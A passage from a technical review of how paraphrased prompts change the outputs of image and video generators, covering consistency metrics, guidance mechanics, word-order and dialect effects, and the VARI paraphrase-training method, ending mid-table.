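Whoever scores the pictures should use the checklist without seeing which wording produced each picture. Automatic scorers that compare a picture with a prompt can also be sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Zhu, Chan and colleagues selected videos only because their scores varied between equivalent prompts, human reviewers found a real defect in 58 out of 100. This rose to 91 out of 100 when a model had also checked the videos against the list of commitments.

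The simplest measures summarise the pass rates for one description.

| Measure | In the invented grid | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over wordings | 0.77 | A bad wording among several good ones |
| Worst-wording score | 0.50 | How the other wordings do |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.40 | Whether any wording works well |
| Mixed success (some wordings pass and others fail) | Yes, if the pass mark is 0.7 | How many wordings fail, and by how much |

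For many descriptions, the last measure is the share of groups in which some wordings pass and others fail. This share depends heavily on the pass mark. If the pass mark were 0.45 instead of 0.7, all five wordings in the grid would pass and the group would no longer count as mixed.

A model that does equally badly on every wording looks consistent. If every wording had a pass rate of 0.10, the gap would be zero and there would be no mixed success. Zhu, Chan and colleagues warn about this and interpret the share of mixed groups alongside the mean and the worst-wording score. They use all four measures to show that their training method makes video generators more consistent.

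The worst-wording score and the gap also exaggerate sensitivity when the samples are small, because they depend on the extremes. Suppose five wordings all have a true pass rate of 0.8 and the tester generates ten independent pictures from each. On average, the worst wording will score about 0.65 and the gap will be almost 0.3. To account for this, the tester can generate more pictures or compare the gap with the one that appears when five batches come from a single wording.

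None of these measures shows whether the same wording fails everywhere. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024), a study of language models that classify text, separates a model's sensitivity to rephrasing from its consistency across similar items. In the kitchen, "cup" might fail in nearly every photograph, and then the user could avoid the word. Avoiding one word would not help if a different wording failed in each photograph.

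### Measures based on the outputs themselves

Pass rates ignore differences among the pictures that fail. For a fuller comparison, the tester can sort the pictures from each wording into outcome categories and measure the divergence between the resulting distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence suits this because it is always finite. In the kitchen example, where "mug" gave the mug a probability of 0.90 and "cup" gave it 0.60, the divergence is about 0.07 nats. Two batches of 20 pictures from a single wording would differ by roughly 0.02 nats by chance, so the tester needs to measure that baseline as well. The result also depends on the choice of categories, because the divergence doesn't reflect shifts within a category.

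The same sorting gives a measure of how much repeated samples vary. If a share s₁ of the pictures show the first outcome, s₂ the second and so on, then

variability = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Variability is the probability that two pictures drawn at random, with replacement, show different outcomes. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) explains why the share of answers in each group matters, as well as the number of groups. Eight answers that split 7 to 1 are more consistent than eight that split 4 to 4, though both form two groups. Their variability is 0.22 and 0.50, respectively. *Beyond the Singular* uses entropy, which ranks the two splits the same way. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) doesn't sort answers into groups, and instead takes one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers.

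Variability within a single wording measures only chance. If "mug" always produced the shelved mug and "cup" always produced the shelved glass, each wording would have a variability of zero, even though changing the word always changed the picture. The tester has to compare the variability of the pooled pictures with the average for the separate wordings. In the kitchen example, the "mug" target has a variability of 0.18 and the "cup" target 0.50, an average of 0.34. Pooling them in equal numbers gives 0.38, so wording adds about 0.045, or 12% of the pooled figure. The change from one target to the other was still enough to reverse the robot's choice of policy, so a small share of the variation doesn't prove that a shift is harmless.

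A language model can also report how probable it considers a given answer, and Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use this to define a prompt sensitivity index. Take N prompts x₁ to x_N with the same intent, and let y_j be the answer to prompt x_j, with a length of L_j tokens (words or pieces of words). The sensitivity for this group is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/L_j) · | ln [ P(y_j | xᵢ) / P(y_j | x_j) ] |

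Each term compares an answer's probability under its own prompt with its probability under another prompt. POSIX is the average of ψ over many groups. For example, a language model writes one success criterion from the "mug" sentence and another from the "cup" sentence. The first criterion has 10 tokens, and its log-probability falls from −5 to −9 under the other prompt. The second has 8 tokens and falls from −6 to −10. Then ψ = (4/10 + 4/8)/2 = 0.45, so swapping the prompt makes each token about 1.6 times less likely on average.

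POSIX can detect changes that accuracy misses. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording and one that gives a different wrong answer each time both have an accuracy of zero, but the second will usually have a higher POSIX. The index can also rise when the answers are identical but the model's confidence in them changes. It does not measure whether the answers are right. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that two answers with the same meaning can have very different probabilities, so POSIX may count a change in an answer's phrasing that makes no difference to the goal. POSIX also requires the model's probabilities, which are hard to obtain for most image and video generators.

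### Giving more credit for distant paraphrases

Kim and colleagues argue that success on "Carefully turn on the stove" should count for less than success on "Is the range hot yet?" Their measure, PRIDE, weights each success by how far the paraphrase is from the original. The distance is

PD = 1 − [ α·S_K + (1 − α)·S_T ]

S_K measures how well the content words match. It finds the most similar word in the paraphrase for each content word in the original, then averages these similarities. S_T measures how well the grammar matches. It takes the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, divides it by the combined size of the trees, and subtracts the result from one. The weight α is normally 0.5. A success scores PD and a failure scores zero.

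For "Turn on the stove", the distance from the original wording is 0.06 for the version with "carefully", 0.36 for "turn on the range" and 0.65 for "Is the range hot yet?" An agent that succeeds on the first two but not the third has a success rate of 67%. When each success is weighted by its distance, the agent scores 0.42 out of a possible 1.07, or 39%.

PRIDE helps identify agents that succeed mostly on easy rewordings, but failing on a near-copy of the original barely lowers the score, even though that failure would be more worrying in practice. It also gives the most credit for success on the paraphrases whose meaning is most open to dispute. Distance from the original doesn't always predict difficulty, either. Kim and colleagues found that success fell as distance rose in all seven robot policies they tested. Li and colleagues, who used a different similarity measure and more conservative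 paraphrases, found a clear relationship between distance and success for OpenVLA but none for the newer policy π0.5.

### Changing the meaning on purpose

A generator that ignored its text and always drew the mug on the shelf would pass every test so far, with a mean of 1 and a gap of zero. The tester should therefore add descriptions such as "put the glass on the shelf" to the grid, with the same seeds and photographs. The pass rate for these descriptions on the mug checklist should be close to zero.

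Changes of word order are a harder test, because a generator can't use a new word as a cue. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemVarBench, a set of 11,454 sentence triples. Each has an original ("a cat chasing a mouse"), a version with a different meaning ("a mouse chasing a cat") and a version with the same meaning ("a mouse being chased by a cat"). GPT-3.5 produced the sentences from templates, language models filtered them, and 15 annotators and three experts checked those that remained.

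The generator draws one image per sentence, and a multimodal model scores how well each image matches each sentence. Let S(T, I) be the score for sentence T and image I, from 0 to 1, with half of it for the objects and half for the relations between them. If T₀ and I₀ are the original sentence and its image, and T₁ and I₁ are a changed sentence and its image, then the difference between the images is

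γ = | S(T₀, I₁) − S(T₀, I₀) | + | S(T₁, I₁) − S(T₁, I₀) |

The final score, SemVarEffect, is γ for the sentence with a different meaning minus γ for the sentence with the same meaning. An ideal generator would score close to 1 when the objects stay the same and all their relations change. A score near zero means the images depend no more on a change of meaning than on a paraphrase.

In the worked example, the image for "a mouse chasing a cat" scores 0.95 against the original sentence, almost as high as the original image, which scores 0.98. Against "a mouse chasing a cat", its own image scores 0.65 and the original image scores 0.55. Adding the two differences gives γ = 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13. For the sentence with the same meaning as the original, γ is 0.04, and subtracting this gives a final score of 0.09. The three images average 0.85 against their own sentences, so a tester who looked only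 at that average would think the generator was doing well.

The best of the 13 image generators in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, scored about 0.2. Scores were lower, at 0.07, when the change affected relations between objects, which a goal such as "put the mug to the left of the glass" depends on.

A low final score can mean that the images barely vary, or that they vary about as much whether or not the meaning changes. The separate values of γ show which. In the cat example, both are small because the generator drew much the same scene each time. The 2024 version of the SemVarBench paper reports the other case for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the scorer. Its γ was 0.43 when the meaning changed and 0.46 when it stayed the same, so its images varied a lot in both cases. With only one image per sentence, chance contributes to both values. This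 should largely cancel out over hundreds of triples, but a tester with a single description needs several seeds.

Li and colleagues apply a similar check to robot policies. They leave the scene and the definition of success unchanged but give the robot the instruction for another task. The share of its success that depends on language is then at most

(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

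Comparing success rates with right and wrong instructions gives an upper limit on the share of successes that depend on the instruction, because a wrong instruction can also actively mislead the robot. On a suite of tasks that involve putting a named object in a basket, a stronger version of OpenVLA succeeded 98.0% of the time with the right instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one. The share is therefore at most about 2%, so a good score with paraphrases on that suite is almost no evidence that the policy interprets them correctly.

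## How rewording changes generated images

Whether "mug" and "cup" lead to the same goal image depends on how the generator turns words into a picture. Researchers have studied this mostly with everyday subjects such as cats, clocks and people. Their results cover how wording affects the image, but not what a robot would then do.

### From words to a picture

Most of the image generators in these studies are diffusion models, which combine a text encoder with a denoising network. The encoder splits the description into tokens and turns each one into a vector that reflects its context. According to *CCG Diffusion* (2026), in encoders such as CLIP's, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a mug and a glass", the word "mug" therefore affects the vector for "glass" but not vice versa, so swapping the nouns changes both vectors.

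The seed determines the starting image, z_T, which is pure noise. At each step t, the denoising network ε receives the noisy image z_t and the embeddings c, and predicts which part of the image is noise. The network uses the text through cross-attention, in which each region of the image gets its own weighted mix of the token vectors. The generator removes some of the predicted noise and repeats this, often for a few dozen steps.

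Left alone, the network tends to follow the text only loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021, strengthens the effect of the text. At each step the network makes one prediction with the description and one with an empty description, ∅, and the generator exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂(z_t, c) = ε(z_t, ∅) + w [ ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, ∅) ]

The guidance weight w is 1 when there is no exaggeration, and users of Stable Diffusion often set it to about 7. Now let c₁ be the "mug" sentence and c₂ the "cup" sentence. At the same noisy image, the predictions for the empty description cancel:

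ε̂(z_t, c₁) − ε̂(z_t, c₂) = w [ ε(z_t, c₁) − ε(z_t, c₂) ]

Suppose that at one point in the image the network predicts 0.20 with no text, 0.30 with "mug" and 0.32 with "cup". With w = 9, the guided predictions are 1.10 and 1.28, so guidance increases the difference between the "mug" and "cup" predictions from 0.02 to 0.18.

That difference carries over into later steps. In a common sampler with no added randomness, the next image is z_{t−1} = a_t z_t + b_t ε̂, where a_t and b_t depend only on the step. Two runs from the same seed start out identical, so after one step they differ by b_T w [ε(z_T, c₁) − ε(z_T, c₂)]. From then on, the network receives different images as well as different wordings. If the "mug" run has reached image z and the "cup" run image z′, their guided predictions differ by

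w [ ε(z, c₁) − ε(z, c₂) ] + [ ε̂(z, c₂) − ε̂(z′, c₂) ]

The term with w is the new difference that the wording adds. The other term is the network's response to the existing difference between the images, which it can increase or reduce. Doubling w therefore doesn't necessarily double the difference between the finished images.

The first few steps of generation have the most effect on where objects appear. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 500 cases in which the generator FLUX.1-dev had arranged two objects in the order the prompt mentioned them. The researchers generated each image again, swapping the two nouns in the prompt partway through. A swap at step 1 changed the layout in about a quarter of the images, and a swap at step 5 changed it in 1–2%. If "cup" makes the generator start on the wrong arrangement, the remaining steps will rarely correct it.

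The formula varies between systems. InstructPix2Pix, the image editor that SuSIE builds on, has a separate weight for the original photograph, but the photograph's terms also cancel when only the instruction changes. FLUX.1-dev takes the weight as an input and imitates the guided prediction in one pass, so the multiplication is only approximate. Janus Pro predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, instead of denoising.

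*When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) comes closest to testing strong guidance and paraphrases together. The study generated images from ten paraphrases of each of three scenes, using the same ten starting noises, and measured how accurately an inversion method could reconstruct the images. Two of the scenes were hard to reconstruct however they were worded, and wording mattered mainly in borderline cases. The study measured reconstruction quality, so it can't show whether the paraphrases produced the same objects.

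### Why synonyms can give different pictures

A generator learns what words mean from captioned pictures, so it may learn little about words that rarely appear in captions. Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DialectGen* by replacing one word of a standard American prompt with a dialect synonym, such as "brinjal" for "eggplant" or "loo" for "bathroom". They kept a pair of prompts only if two speakers of the dialect agreed that both had the same meaning and that the new one was unambiguous. An automatic scorer then rated how well the images from each prompt matched the American prompt. The table gives the percentage by which the score fell when the prompt used the dialect word.

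| Generator | Short prompts | Longer prompts | British words, short prompts | Indian English words, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 32 | 21 | 11 | 43 |
| DALL-E 3, no prompt rewriting | 24 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| DALL-E 3, with prompt rewriting | 18 | 11 | 6 | 23 |
| gpt-image-1 | 19 | 11 | 5 | 27 |

This is good evidence that a true synonym can change what a picture shows, because it averages over several seeds and the human ratings closely agree with the scorer. Zhou and colleagues also report that the drops correlate with how often a word appears in the training data. When they retrained only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on dialect words, its scores on five dialects rose to about the level for American English, so the problem was probably in the encoder. "Mug" and "cup" are both common words, so the British column is a better guide to them than the Indian one.

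Many synonyms have little effect on a prompt's embedding. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) changed category names, prompt templates and words for attributes such as colour and texture, and the prompts' embeddings generally remained very similar. Similar embeddings can still produce different images, because guidance multiplies any remaining difference.

Word order is the cause with the strongest evidence. In two large sets of web images, Zhang and colleagues selected captions that mention two things side by side. The thing mentioned first was on the left in 89% of the pictures in one set and 87% in the other. Image generators have learned this pattern. Given prompts with no spatial words, such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", OpenAI's GPT-Image put the first animal or object on the same side about 93% of the time, and the other eight models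 did so 76% to 96% of the time.

Image models tend to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left, even when that makes the picture wrong. On a clock face, for example, 9 belongs on the left and 3 on the right, regardless of which the prompt mentions first. Across 400 prompts with a correct arrangement of this kind, GPT-Image was right 80% of the time when the order of mention matched the arrangement and 15% when it didn't. Google's first Nano Banana model was right 93% and 18% of the time, respectively. To test the cause, Zhang and colleagues retrained FLUX.1-dev on 2,000 captioned images that included mirrored copies with unchanged captions. Its accuracy when the order didn't match the arrangement rose from 25% to 49%.

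Order of mention matters less when a model edits a photograph, as SuSIE does to make subgoals. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a picture of two subjects and a prompt assigning each one an action. Reversing the order of mention lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points, compared with 54 to 80 points for pictures made from text alone. However, when the instruction didn't say which subject should act ("one animal is sleeping"), the models tended to favour one side. GPT-Image chose the same side about 68% of the time and Qwen-Image 92%. If "cup" could mean either the mug or the glass, an editing model's choice might therefore depend on their positions. A tester can check this by swapping the two on the counter and generating the goal image again.

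Other explanations are still conjecture. *RADIANCE* (2026) proposes that an object's usual appearance can suppress an unusual attribute, so that a request for a dolphin with thorns yields an ordinary dolphin. *Consistent text-to-image generation via scene de-contextualization* (2025) found that putting the scene before the subject in a prompt slightly changed the output of the generator SDXL, and suggests that earlier words receive more weight in cross-attention. Neither explanation has been directly supported by a paraphrase test. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) documents that number and position phrases are scarce in the captions of LAION-2B, a widely used training dataset, and this scarcity may also make such phrases fragile.

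### How much images vary under one prompt

Images generated from the same prompt differ a lot between seeds, so any effect of wording has to be distinguished from that variation. In *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people judged 1,500 pairs of images, with both images in each pair generated from the same prompt. They rated about 20% of the pairs as highly similar, 40% as moderately similar, 30% as slightly similar and 10% as not similar. Moderately similar pairs typically shared their composition and style, while slightly similar pairs shared only their style. Changing only the seed therefore seems to have changed the composition in the roughly 40% of pairs rated slightly similar or not similar.

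Tang and colleagues used these ratings to calibrate an automatic score, W1KP, which matched human judgments 78% of the time. They generated 300 images for each of 50 prompts. Imagen, a Google model, began to produce near-repeats after 10 to 50 seeds, and SDXL and DALL-E 3 after 50 to 200. Testing a prompt with only a few seeds can therefore miss much of what it may produce.

Longer prompts and more concrete words gave images that were more similar to one another, while words with several senses gave more varied ones. DALL-E 3's images for "a matte orange ball in the center against a pure white background" were nearly identical, with a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1. The score for "orange ball against white background" was 0.68, partly because "orange" can also mean the fruit. The effects of concreteness and multiple senses held up when Tang and colleagues used 500 single words as prompts.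 Two paraphrases may therefore usually produce the same picture but differ in how often they produce something else. Adding detail does not fully solve this, because Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025) found in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* that more complex prompts reduced variety but also made images match their prompts less well.

The number of objects in a generated image can depend on the starting noise as well as the prompt. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) changed the number in prompts for 64 types of object while keeping the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fixed. When prompts asked for two to eight objects, changing the number affected the count far more than changing the noise did. When they asked for 12 to 30, replacing only the finest part of the noise changed the count about two thirds as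 much as changing the number did. Asking for 25 instead of 12 produced more desks but fewer coils. If two paraphrases ask for 20 mugs and the images show 17 and 23, the difference may come entirely from the noise.

### Tests with equivalent prompts

In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) report the highest published failure rates for paraphrases. They wrote 800 pairs of logically equivalent prompts about a few animals and fruits, such as "there is a cat and a dog" and "there is a dog and a cat". They generated 1,600 images with DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev and used an object detector to compare the two images in each pair. A pair failed if the images differed in their objects, the number of each object, or any relative positions the prompt specified.

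Overall, 65% of the pairs failed (59% for FLUX.1-dev and 71% for DALL-E 3). The errors included missing, duplicated and misplaced objects. In about 8% of cases, the generator wrote words into the picture, mostly when the prompt was long and convoluted. FLUX.1-dev failed on only 21% of the simplest pairs, which joined objects with "and" and gave no positions. Adding vertical positions raised its failure rate to 63% on average, and adding horizontal positions raised it to as much as 85%.

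These rates overstate paraphrase sensitivity, mainly because Shen and colleagues report neither shared seeds nor a control in which the same prompt ran twice. Suppose a generator draws the right scene 59% of the time whatever the wording, and its mistakes never match. Both images would be right in 0.59² ≈ 35% of pairs, and the other 65% would fail even though wording had no effect. By the same calculation, a generator that is right 89% of the time would produce the 21% failure rate for simple pairs.

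The prompts are a further problem. Shen and colleagues nested equivalent phrases inside one another to avoid sentences with several correct pictures, but this produced sentences that few people would write. Some still allow several correct pictures. "It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog" is true of a picture with only a cat and of a picture with only a dog, but generating one of each would count as a failure. The templates printed for the counting test are not equivalent, because they pair one cat and two dogs with two cats and one dog. The counting results can't serve as evidence about paraphrases unless the actual prompts were different.

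*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found a much milder effect. The study altered image descriptions in ways meant to preserve their meaning, then measured the change in CLIPScore, an automatic rating of how well an image fits a text, for eight generators. The average change per image was between 5% and 7% of the original score. Some scores rose and others fell, so the changes largely cancelled out. For example, DALL-E 3's mean score rose by only 0.6%, although its individual scores moved by 5.6% on average.

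That stability is only partly reassuring, because CLIPScore is weak on counts and on relations between objects, a limitation reported in the study. A picture of the glass on the shelf could score almost as well as one of the mug. The comparison also has no baseline from running the same description twice, so chance may account for some or all of the 5–7%.

Some generators fail on position even when the prompt isn't reworded. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty and Arora, 2025) started with 9,216 pictures of a square, circle or triangle in one quarter of a blank image. GPT-4o described each picture, five generators drew new pictures from the descriptions, and GPT-4o named the shape and quarter in the results. The generators, three versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Janus Pro, struggled to reproduce the original shape and quarter. GPT-4o's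 own errors probably explain little of the failure, since it scored 1.0 for shape and 0.95 for quarter on the original pictures. The Stable Diffusion models struggled even at a guidance weight of 9, so strong guidance does not make up for a network that has learned positions poorly.

### Searches for the worst wording

Some high failure rates come from programs that search for prompts that make the generator fail. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that added or replaced words in prompts such as "a photo of a bat", keeping the object's name, until a classifier no longer recognised the object in the image. The program succeeded for 91% of 1,000 object types with short prompts and 81% with long ones. Random changes succeeded for 79% and 41% respectively.

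These changes usually alter the prompt's meaning, so they aren't paraphrases. Adding "and a ball" to "a photo of a bat" turned the animal into a baseball bat, which is a sensible reading of the new prompt. In another example, the program replaced "peak" with "peafowl", and the mountain disappeared. The method uses a similarity score to limit how far the prompt's meaning may drift, but the short prompts it found averaged only 0.72 in similarity to the originals.

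Even when restricted to true paraphrases, a search can find failures that an ordinary test would rarely encounter. If 2% of wordings fail, a search through 100 independent wordings will find at least one failure about 87% of the time. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) lists worst-case robustness separately from probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often failures occur. Later generators remain vulnerable to searches. On one set of deliberately difficult prompts in *MMDT* (2025), the best model was right 62% of the time. Someone who types a few natural sentences will probably see far fewer failures than a search finds, unless an adversary can choose the wording.

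### The newest generators

The newest image generators have mostly not been tested on paraphrased prompts. For example, no published test of GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana 2.1 appears to compare equivalent wordings over several seeds.

*LogicVal* (2026) includes a small test of rewording on GPT-Image-2 and other models. Its prompts give a number of objects and a logical rule that the scene must satisfy. Stating the rule in more detail raised GPT-Image-2's success rate from 0.58 to 0.61 and barely affected the others. These averages don't show whether the same prompts succeeded both times, so the outcome could have changed for anywhere from 3% to 81% of GPT-Image-2's prompts. Counting was the main weakness, since GPT-Image-2's success rate rose from 0.58 to 0.83 when the number of objects no longer mattered.

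The user's words may never reach the image generator. According to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), every prompt for Gemini-3-Pro-Image, Nano Banana 2.1 or GPT-Image-2.5 passes through a language model first, while some of Alibaba's models let the user turn rewriting off. Rewriting could turn "mug" and "cup" into the same detailed description or add different details to each. For DALL-E 3, rewriting reduced the average drop for dialect words but did not remove it. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), rewriting prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 helped considerably with text inside images but very little with spatial reasoning.

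Newer models may also vary less between seeds. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) shows GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drawing rings and hearts for "marriage", though the example has only three images. If this pattern is general, a misreading of "cup" would recur with almost every seed. It would be easier to detect than an occasional error, but trying another seed would rarely fix it.

### Which differences change the goal

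Most visual differences between two pictures are irrelevant to what a person has asked a robot to do. The commitment checklist identifies the differences that matter.

| Difference between the "mug" and "cup" pictures | Same goal? |
|---|---|
| Warmer light or softer shadows | Yes |
| The mug at the other end of the shelf | Yes, if the description leaves the end open |
| The glass on the shelf instead of the mug | No |
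| Two mugs on the shelf | No |
| The mug on the counter below the shelf | No |
| The mug in a different colour | No, because the robot can't make the mug match |

Changes in style and lighting don't matter to the person, but they may still affect a policy that compares images closely. Mentioning the mug before the glass may also move the mug to the left of the image, which is harmless only if the person accepts either side and the robot can reach both.

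Some evidence suggests that wording affects framing more than content. *ContextBias* (2026) labelled the people, objects and camera framing in images from four generators and checked whether each label's frequency changed between versions of a prompt. About 95% of the object labels showed no significant change, compared with 58% to 72% of the camera labels in Stable Diffusion 3.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image. Some of the prompt versions also changed the location or activity, so this was a harder test than paraphrasing. However, the average object label appeared in only about 0.3% of images, and a statistical test will miss most changes in something so rare. Changes in the camera labels were easier to detect because those labels were far more common, at 23% in SDXL.

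Overall resemblance is a poor way to compare goal images. Two edits of the same kitchen photograph, one with the mug on the shelf and one with the glass there, could score as almost identical on a similarity measure such as W1KP, even though they show different goals. A change of lighting could lower the score without changing the goal.

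## How rewording changes generated videos

A video plan can go wrong in more ways than a goal image can. For "put the mug on the shelf", the video has to show a hand grasping the mug rather than a nearby glass, lifting it, carrying it to the shelf and letting go, in that order. The final frame normally depends on all of these steps, so if one wording makes the hand reach for the glass, the video will probably end with the glass on the shelf.

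Video models also sometimes reach the right final frame through implausible motion. In the test of Large Video Planner, Chen and colleagues had annotators score the contact, the final frame and the whole task separately. One of the models compared, Hunyuan I2V, showed a hand touching the right object in 68.7% of its videos and reached the right final frame in 27.3%, but completed the task with plausible motion in only 13.5%. About half of its videos with the right final frame therefore had the wrong contact or implausible motion. These errors would affect a robot that copies the hand's motion, but not one that uses only the last frame as a goal image.

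### The spread between wordings

The most detailed measurements of paraphrase sensitivity in video come from the VARI study by Zhu, Chan and colleagues. They added checked rewordings to the prompts in two standard tests of video generators, VBench and T2V-CompBench, so that each intended scene had a group of equivalent wordings. The table shows VBench semantic scores, which run from 0 to 100. "Untrained" means HunyuanVideo-1.5, an open model from Tencent, before any extra training. VideoDPO is an existing method that trains the model on preferences between videos, one prompt at a time.

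| | Average | Worst wording | Gap between best and worst | Groups mixing passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.29 | 61.27 | 11.74 | 11.38% |
| VideoDPO | 70.16 | 65.18 | 9.19 | 8.72% |
| VARI, shared videos only | 71.36 | 67.12 | 6.51 | 6.08% |
| VARI, complete | 72.68 | 68.73 | 5.84 | 5.27% |

For the untrained model, a user with an unlucky wording would get a video that scores about 7 points below the average for the same scene. Some of the 11.74-point gap is probably due to chance, because five videos made from a single wording would also differ. Zhu and colleagues don't report by how much, so the share that comes from wording is unknown. Comparisons between models are safer, since every model received the same prompts and seeds.

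A video passes if it reaches the untrained model's median score for that type of prompt, which is different from showing everything the prompt asks for. The 11.38% share of mixed groups therefore doesn't mean that one description in nine is fully shown under one wording but not under another.

One of the study's examples shows why the gap should be considered together with the scores. One prompt is "A boy reading in front of a bench", and the other mentions the bench first and places it behind him. Before VARI training, the model put the boy on the bench both times, which is a common scene. The videos were consistent, but neither showed the requested scene. After training, the videos differed more, with the boy sitting on the grass in one and standing in the other, but both showed him in front of the bench as requested.

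A language model wrote the rewordings in these tests, so Zhu and colleagues also tried captions that different people had written for the same video clip. They kept 619 groups in which the captions agreed on the people, actions and relations. With a different automatic scorer, the untrained model had an average gap of 6.18 points, and 9.21% of the groups were mixed. VARI training reduced the gap to 4.03 points and the share of mixed groups to 4.85%, so the benefit isn't limited to one language model's style of rewording.

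All of these videos came from text alone. A robot's video planner usually starts from a photograph as well, so the initial contents of the scene don't depend on the wording.

### Training on groups of paraphrases

VARI changes the generator itself, so it adds no work when the model is used later. Zhu and colleagues began with 5,000 descriptions and four checked rewordings of each. They generated a video for each of the five wordings with each of four seeds, for a total of 100,000 videos. Automatic scorers rated each video against all five wordings, and a separate model checked the most promising successes and failures against the list of commitments.

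In the first stage of training, all five wordings learn from the same valid video, whichever wording produced it. The researchers add noise to the video, and the model predicts how to remove it under each wording. Let h₁ to h₅ be the five predictions, h̄ their average and u the correct answer. The training penalty is the average squared error, which splits into two parts:

(1/5) Σ ‖hᵢ − u‖² = ‖h̄ − u‖² + (1/5) Σ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

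The term with h̄ and u measures the error of the average prediction across wordings, and the other term measures how much the predictions disagree. If the correct answer at one point in the video is 1.0, and four wordings predict 0.9 while the fifth predicts 0.4, the average is 0.8 and each term adds 0.04 to the penalty. Training on a shared video therefore pulls the predictions together without a separate rule for consistency. Zhu and colleagues keep up to two valid videos per description so that the model doesn't learn a single correct picture for each scene.

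The second stage teaches the model what to avoid, using pairs of videos in which one shows the requested scene and the other doesn't. In 72% of the pairs, both videos came from the same seed but different wordings, so the starting noise can't explain why one failed. In the kitchen example, such a pair might be a "mug" video that ends with the mug on the shelf and a "cup" video that ends with the glass on the shelf.

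For each wording i, a margin Δᵢ measures how far the model has moved towards the success and away from the failure since the end of the first stage. The main part of the loss is the average of −ln σ(0.3 Δᵢ) over the wordings, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Averaging after the logarithm keeps good wordings from cancelling out a bad one. If 0.3 Δᵢ is 4 for four wordings and −4 for the fifth, the loss is about 0.82, nearly all of it from the fifth. Averaging the margins first would give a loss of only 0.09, and training would do little to improve the model on the bad wording.

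The method can only teach scenes that the generator already gets right at least occasionally. About 13% of the descriptions produced neither a usable success nor a usable failure. Descriptions with three or four commitments yielded a valid video 92% of the time, compared with 79% for those with seven or more, so long and exacting descriptions were more likely to be missing from the first stage. However, they supplied pairs for the second stage more often, in 70% of cases compared with 54% for the shortest descriptions.

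### What made the difference

Ordinary preference training with VideoDPO alone raised the score for the worst wording from 61.27 to 65.18, about half of the total improvement. To find out what the rest depended on, Zhu and colleagues trained variants of the model and compared them on held-out T2V-CompBench prompts.

| Variant | Worst wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one wording at a time | 46.77 | 4.49 |
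| Preferences, several wordings | 47.03 | 4.34 |
| A separate target video for each wording | 47.51 | 3.69 |
| Shared videos for all wordings | 48.88 | 2.57 |
| Shared videos, then ordinary preferences | 48.64 | 3.28 |
| Complete method | 49.51 | 2.29 |

On its own, showing the model more paraphrases barely helped. Most of the reduction in the gap came from giving every wording the same target. Large Video Planner's training clips each had several captions, partly to make the model robust to language, but Chen and colleagues didn't test paraphrases. The VARI result is a reason not to assume that varied captions were enough, although it comes from a much shorter phase of training.

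Adding ordinary preference training after the shared videos raised the average score but slightly lowered the score for the worst wording. Removing the preference for same-seed pairs lowered the worst-wording score only from 49.51 to 49.28, about as much as scores vary between training runs. Checking the paraphrases mattered more. In a separate comparison, five checked paraphrases gave a worst-wording score of 46.81, while five unchecked ones gave 43.39, no better than the 43.87 from two checked ones.

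The method also worked on LTX-2.3, a video model from Lightricks. On the extended T2V-CompBench, the model's worst-wording score rose from 41.86 to 45.76 and its gap fell from 5.48 to 3.01.

A generator could become more consistent by making nearly the same video every time or by responding less to the text, so Zhu and colleagues tested for both. Across eight seeds per prompt, the trained HunyuanVideo-1.5 kept 96.5% of the original variety in appearance and 95.8% of the variety in motion. They also wrote 200 pairs of prompts that differed in exactly one count, position, role or order of events, and measured how much better each video matched its own prompt than the other one. This margin rose with training from 11.36 to 13.90 points on a 100-point scale, so the model responded more to real changes of meaning. The margin was smallest for the order of events, at 9.52 points before training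 and 11.98 after.

The model was still unreliable after it became more consistent. Its T2V-CompBench score for showing the right number of objects rose only from 23.24 to 26.87 out of 100. If a person asks for three mugs, the model may now fail in much the same way however they word the description.

### Automatic prompt rewriting

Many video systems, like many image generators, first use a language model to expand the request into something closer to the captions the generator learned from. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a study of Google's Veo, treats the generator and the language-model rewriter in Veo's programming interface as one black box. Large Video Planner's 59.3% success rate also comes from a test with rewritten instructions. Volunteers wrote the instructions, but Google's Gemini added detail before the planner received them, so the test doesn't show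 how the planner handles the volunteers' own phrasing.

Rewriting a prompt can greatly improve the resulting video. Zhu and colleagues repeated their T2V-CompBench test with HunyuanVideo-1.5's official rewriter switched on and scored every video against the original request.

| Prompt | Model | Standard test | Worst wording | Gap | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
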